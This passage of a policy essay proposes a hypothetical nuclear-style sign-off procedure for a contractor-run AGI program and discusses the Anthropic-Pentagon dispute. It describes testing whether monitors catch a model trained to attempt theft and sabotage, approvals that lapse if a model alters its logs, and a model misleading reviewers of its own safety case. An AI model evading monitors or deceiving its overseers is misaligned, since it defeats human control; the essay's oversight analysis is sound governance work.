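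A government could also restrict what evaluators publish more than a company can. An evaluator who ignores a company's trade-secret redactions might face a lawsuit, but one who publishes a finding that the government has classified might go to prison. Donors could not learn about classified findings from the work they funded, so a group like METR would probably need funding from Congress.

Secrecy still allows some public reporting. The Safety Board publishes weekly reports on plants that handle plutonium and assemble warheads, because a memo about a broken sprinkler reveals little about how to build a bomb. Evaluators of an AI model would find it harder to separate safety findings from secrets. If they discovered that the model could design a new pathogen, or found a way around its safeguards, an enemy could use a detailed account of what they found.

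The evaluators would then have to persuade a few cleared officials and members of Congress instead of the public, which would seriously weaken any body that relies mainly on persuasion. The Board's twice-yearly list of denials would still work, because Congress can learn from it that the department is withholding something without learning what. An AGI program's evaluators could send a classified list of refusals to the relevant committees and publish only the number. Outsiders would not learn what the model could do, but they could see if the number rose from zero to eight in a year.

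## A worked sign-off procedure for a contractor-run AGI program

No government has a sign-off procedure for AGI. The hypothetical one below applies the nuclear steps to a program in which a federal field office oversees a contractor. The program, including its rules and figures, is invented. The contractor already runs an approved model, Model A, and wants to train a successor, Model B, with four times as much computing power.

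### From training run to public release

The contractor needs federal approval three times:

| | Training run | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor submits | Computing plan, forecast of abilities, security plan | Safety case for named uses, tests with safeguards off, list of systems the model can reach | Updated safety case, record of internal use, misuse tests, withdrawal plan |
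| Federal reviewers | Specialists in forecasting and security | Specialists in monitoring and hacking | The same, plus experts on biological and chemical misuse |
| Who signs | Field office manager | Field office manager, or the program head if a safeguard falls short | Program head |
| Written reasons explain | Why the forecast is credible, and what happens if it is too low | Why the monitor would catch a model that tried to evade it | Why the safeguards would hold against determined users |
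| Conditions | Computing cap, pauses for testing | Limits on tools, task length and copies; expiry after six months | Limits on who may use the model; prompt reports of serious failures |
| Approval lapses if | Abilities exceed the forecast, or someone breaches security | The contractor adds a tool or turns off a monitor, or the model alters its logs | Safeguards fail more often than the safety case allows, or the contractor changes the model |

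Before the training run, the contractor uses results from smaller models to forecast that Model B will solve 40 percent of a set of hard hacking tasks, compared with 15 percent for Model A. The reviewers doubt that anyone can forecast this precisely, so they ask what would happen if the true figure were 70 percent. A model that capable would be more attractive to thieves, and the contractor's security plan would be too weak to protect it. The manager approves the run on condition that the contractor strengthens its security to suit the higher figure before starting, and pauses for tests after each 25 percent of the computing.

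At the halfway pause, Model B already solves 45 percent of the tasks, more than forecast, so the approval lapses. The contractor cannot resume until it submits a new forecast and the manager signs again.

The program tests models in an isolated environment that officials have already approved, so Model B does not need separate approval to enter it. Before the model enters, an inspector checks the isolation by trying to open an outside website from the test machines.

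The contractor then applies to use Model B as a coding agent for its own engineers. The program's standard requires a monitor to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. The contractor reports that a version of the model trained to misbehave made 500 attempts at theft and sabotage, and that the monitor caught them all.

The reviewers send this back because 500 attempts are too few. A monitor that missed 1 in 170 would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 500. To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the contractor needs about 3,000 attempts without a miss (0.999^3000 = 0.05). It runs 3,000, and the monitor misses four, or 1 in 750.

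The field office manager therefore cannot approve the full request, but can approve a narrower use in which Model B writes code and a person must check it before it runs outside an isolated machine. If the contractor wants the model to work unsupervised before the monitor improves, the program head must decide and a central safety official must agree, as when a nuclear facility's estimated dose exceeds the evaluation guideline.

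After two months of internal use, the contractor applies to release Model B. The public would get a version that filters dangerous requests, and a few security firms would get one without the filters. Each version needs its own approval even though the underlying model is identical, because an approval of "the model" would not specify which version officials had judged safe. Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable 5 passes some hacking, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable one. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards.

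Before the program head signs, inspectors send forbidden requests to the finished public service to check that the filters are on. The approval does not allow the contractor to publish the model's weights.

### Review times and release dates

AI companies release models about as often as nuclear officials finish a routine review:

| Leading Claude model | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
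| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 61 |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 63 |

The first two dates come from headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the Mythos date comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The average interval between dates is 66 days, and the median nuclear review takes 68. If AI reviews took as long as nuclear reviews, about half would still be unfinished when the next leading model was ready.

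The curve's estimate that about 25 percent would finish within 30 days is close to the 28 percent (37 of 131 submittals) that the Department of Energy's chart shows for the first month. Three approvals in a row, at the nuclear average of 143 days each, would take 429 days, more than six times the interval between releases.

These figures cover only routine changes. Contractors told the department's inspectors that rewriting an old safety analysis to the 2014 standard and getting it approved took from one year to more than five. The first safety case for an AGI program might take about as long, although later ones could reuse much of it.

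The contractor can shorten the wait by submitting documents early. Suppose the internal deployment review takes 68 days. Reviewers spend 40 of them on material that exists before training ends, such as the list of dangers, the security plan and the design of the monitor. If the contractor submits this material 40 days before the model is finished, it waits 28 days afterward. If two teams divide the remaining tests equally, the wait falls to 14 days.

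This saving requires more reviewers, who must check that the finished model still matches the early documents. It also does little for the slowest cases. On the nuclear curve, about one review in ten would take more than 325 days, and the same head start would still leave 285 days of a 325-day review. The program should therefore keep Model A in service and limit Model B to work already approved, rather than treat a missed deadline as consent.

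### Knowledge, rivals and loyalty

Federal reviewers can notice that 500 tests are too few even if only the developer understands Model B well enough to build it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud companies already evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it for military operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those evaluations.

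The objection still has some force, because checking whether a model does its job is easier than finding abilities it might be hiding. An expert panel can help the manager weigh difficult evidence. Both federal field offices at Hanford use a Senior Review Board to check the evaluation of a complex change before the approving official signs. If the panel cannot tell whether Model B is safe for a particular use, the manager should refuse that use or restrict what the model can reach. The contractor would then lose out from the uncertainty, which gives it a reason to produce better evidence.

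A delay could also let a rival take the lead. If a rival is 90 days behind, a 68-day review could use up about three-quarters of the lead, and a 14-day review about one-sixth. The loss would usually be smaller because the contractor can continue other research during a review. It would be largest when the review delays internal deployment, since Model B could speed up that research. The program should therefore assign its extra reviewers to internal deployment first. Strong security also protects the lead, because a rival that stole Model B would catch up at once.

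This procedure still trades speed against safety. If the rival were only 20 days behind, even a 14-day review would use up most of the lead, and the government might reasonably accept more risk. The approval should then cite the rival as the reason for accepting that risk and include an expiry date. Otherwise, a later official might mistake a wartime exception for the normal standard.

The officials who sign off also work for the program and want it to succeed. Separate reviewers and a record of their dissent make it harder for these officials to ignore a problem. The program could also stop tying managers' bonuses to release dates and have another agency decide reviewers' pay and promotion. But the program head could still overrule everyone below them.

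### Safety analyses written by AI

AI would probably write much of Model B's safety case, and federal reviewers would be tempted to use AI to check it, because people could not read all the test records in time. The two systems might make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

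Suppose an AI writer leaves a serious error in 1 of every 10 safety cases, and an AI reviewer misses 1 in 10 such errors. If their failures are independent, 1 safety case in 100 passes with a serious error. If the reviewer cannot detect half of the writer's errors and misses a tenth of the rest, between 5 and 6 in 100 pass with a serious error.

A reviewer from another developer would therefore help, but not enough. Officials could plant known faults in sample safety cases and measure how many the reviewing AI finds, although this tests only the kinds of fault that people have thought of. Human reviewers should check the few assumptions the conclusion depends on most, and rerun a random sample of tests from the original records. Model B should not write or review its own safety case, because a model that wanted to be deployed would have a motive to mislead.

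### Approval as political leverage

The procedure can restrain the contractor but not the government. The field office manager and the program head both answer to the President. If the President wanted to use Model B to watch political opponents, these officials could sign, or the President could replace them with people who would. The officials could also withhold approval until the contractor agreed to something unrelated to safety.

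The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the closest real example, although it concerned purchasing rather than safety approval. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

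On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers considered a danger to national security that lets the government exclude them from sensitive work. He also warned that he might instead treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that his order to contractors had no basis in statute. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which might help evaluate a government AGI, sent Anthropic stop-work orders the following week.

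In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the government argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier that might interfere with a lawful operation. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit accepted this argument by two votes to one on September 25. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped tasks that government users requested. A dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Department of War unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

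Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. They held that the law covers this kind of control even if the company's motives are good.

They also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. They reasoned that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon acted only when contract talks failed (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders.

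A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a narrower law, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assigned that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

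Both rulings can stand, because the appeals court applied a broader law and had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request.

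The judges disagreed about the law and the government's motive, but nobody disputes that Hegseth threatened a national security penalty to change a contract term. An official who had to sign off on Model B could apply similar pressure more quietly by leaving the application unsigned. If the official gave no written reasons for the delay, the contractor would have little to challenge in court.

Litigation is also slow. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation because of an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's final ruling came 206 days after Hegseth signed the designation, about three times the average interval between releases of Anthropic's leading models.

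The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. That is a good reason to deny a contractor the final word, but it doesn't mean one official should have it, since Congress could set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons instead.

### Two signatures and other remedies

Four common remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

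| Remedy | Can it stop the government's own deployment? | Does it protect the contractor from pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Two signatures | Yes, if the signers answer to different people | No, because either signer can refuse |
| Notice to Congress | Only if Congress acts | Slightly |
| Published reasons | No | Yes, if the contractor can appeal |
| Outside veto | Yes | No, because it adds another official who can refuse |

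Secret surveillance warrants already need approval from two branches of government. The Attorney General or another senior official approves an application, and then a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve it too. But the judge relies heavily on what the government submits. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had granted. A second signer for Model B would therefore need direct access to the model and its test records.

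Notice to Congress can be an empty formality. The narrower supply-chain law required Hegseth to explain which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six identical letters to congressional committees left that explanation out, and Congress did not ask for it. The omission mattered only because Anthropic sued. For Model B, the law could require a full explanation 15 days before deployment, to give Congress time to respond. The law could not let a committee block the deployment, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive decision of this kind.

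Even a classified program could publish the date of a decision, the signers and the standard that the model met or failed. Outsiders could not tell from the published reasons whether a plausible technical excuse was invented, so the contractor also needs a right to appeal to someone who can examine the evidence.

An outside veto would restrain the government most, but it could take much longer. The NRC lists a ten-month independent safety review of the propulsion plant for the Navy's Columbia-class submarines. This shows that a civilian regulator can examine a secret military reactor, but ten months is four or five times the interval between Claude models. An outside reviewer of Model B would therefore have to start work when the contractor first applied to train it.

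The outside signer would also need protection from the President. On February 28, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic, the NRC refused an internal request to use a Claude model. That decision concerned office software, not safety, but it shows how quickly a nominally independent agency can follow the President's lead. A law could give the outside signer a fixed term and limit the grounds for removal, as far as the courts allow.

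The remedies work best in combination. For Model B, the law could require both the program head and an independent official to approve any deployment, including use by the government itself, and let either one stop a deployment in an emergency. A refusal would have to cite a safety reason listed in the law. If the officials had not decided within 90 days, the contractor could appeal as if they had refused, but it could not deploy the model in the meantime. This would prevent officials from gaining leverage by delaying a decision, without making approval automatic when a review is slow.

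### How to recognize a real approval

Following the prescribed method does not prove that an approval is sound. In the Safety Board's *Recommendation 2023-01* (2024), the Board criticizes the Los Alamos field office for approving a deficient safety document on moving radioactive materials around the site. The office had approved it because it met the methods accepted under federal rules. An observer should look for evidence that officials examined the substance:

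| What to check | Sign of a real approval | Sign of a formal one |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | They explain why particular tests were convincing | They repeat the contractor's conclusion or the wording of the law |
| Reviewers | They have no role in the schedule or the contract | They are negotiating with the contractor |
| Drafts | Records show what the reviewers made the contractor change | Only the final version survives |
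| Decisions | Officials sometimes refuse or narrow a request | Every request succeeds by the planned date |
| Conditions | Work stops if the contractor misses a deadline | Officials keep extending the deadline |
| Standards | They stay the same while officials review the model | Officials loosen them shortly before signing |

An approval can show one of the warning signs for an innocent reason. For example, a contractor may never receive a refusal because it corrects its mistakes in early drafts. An observer therefore needs to see the drafts as well as the decisions.

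Some checks work even in a classified program. If the President announces Model B's launch date before the reviewers have received its final test results, an outsider can see that a refusal would embarrass the people who appoint the signers. An inspector with a security clearance could also pick one condition from an old approval and ask to see the equipment, test result or shutdown order that satisfied it.
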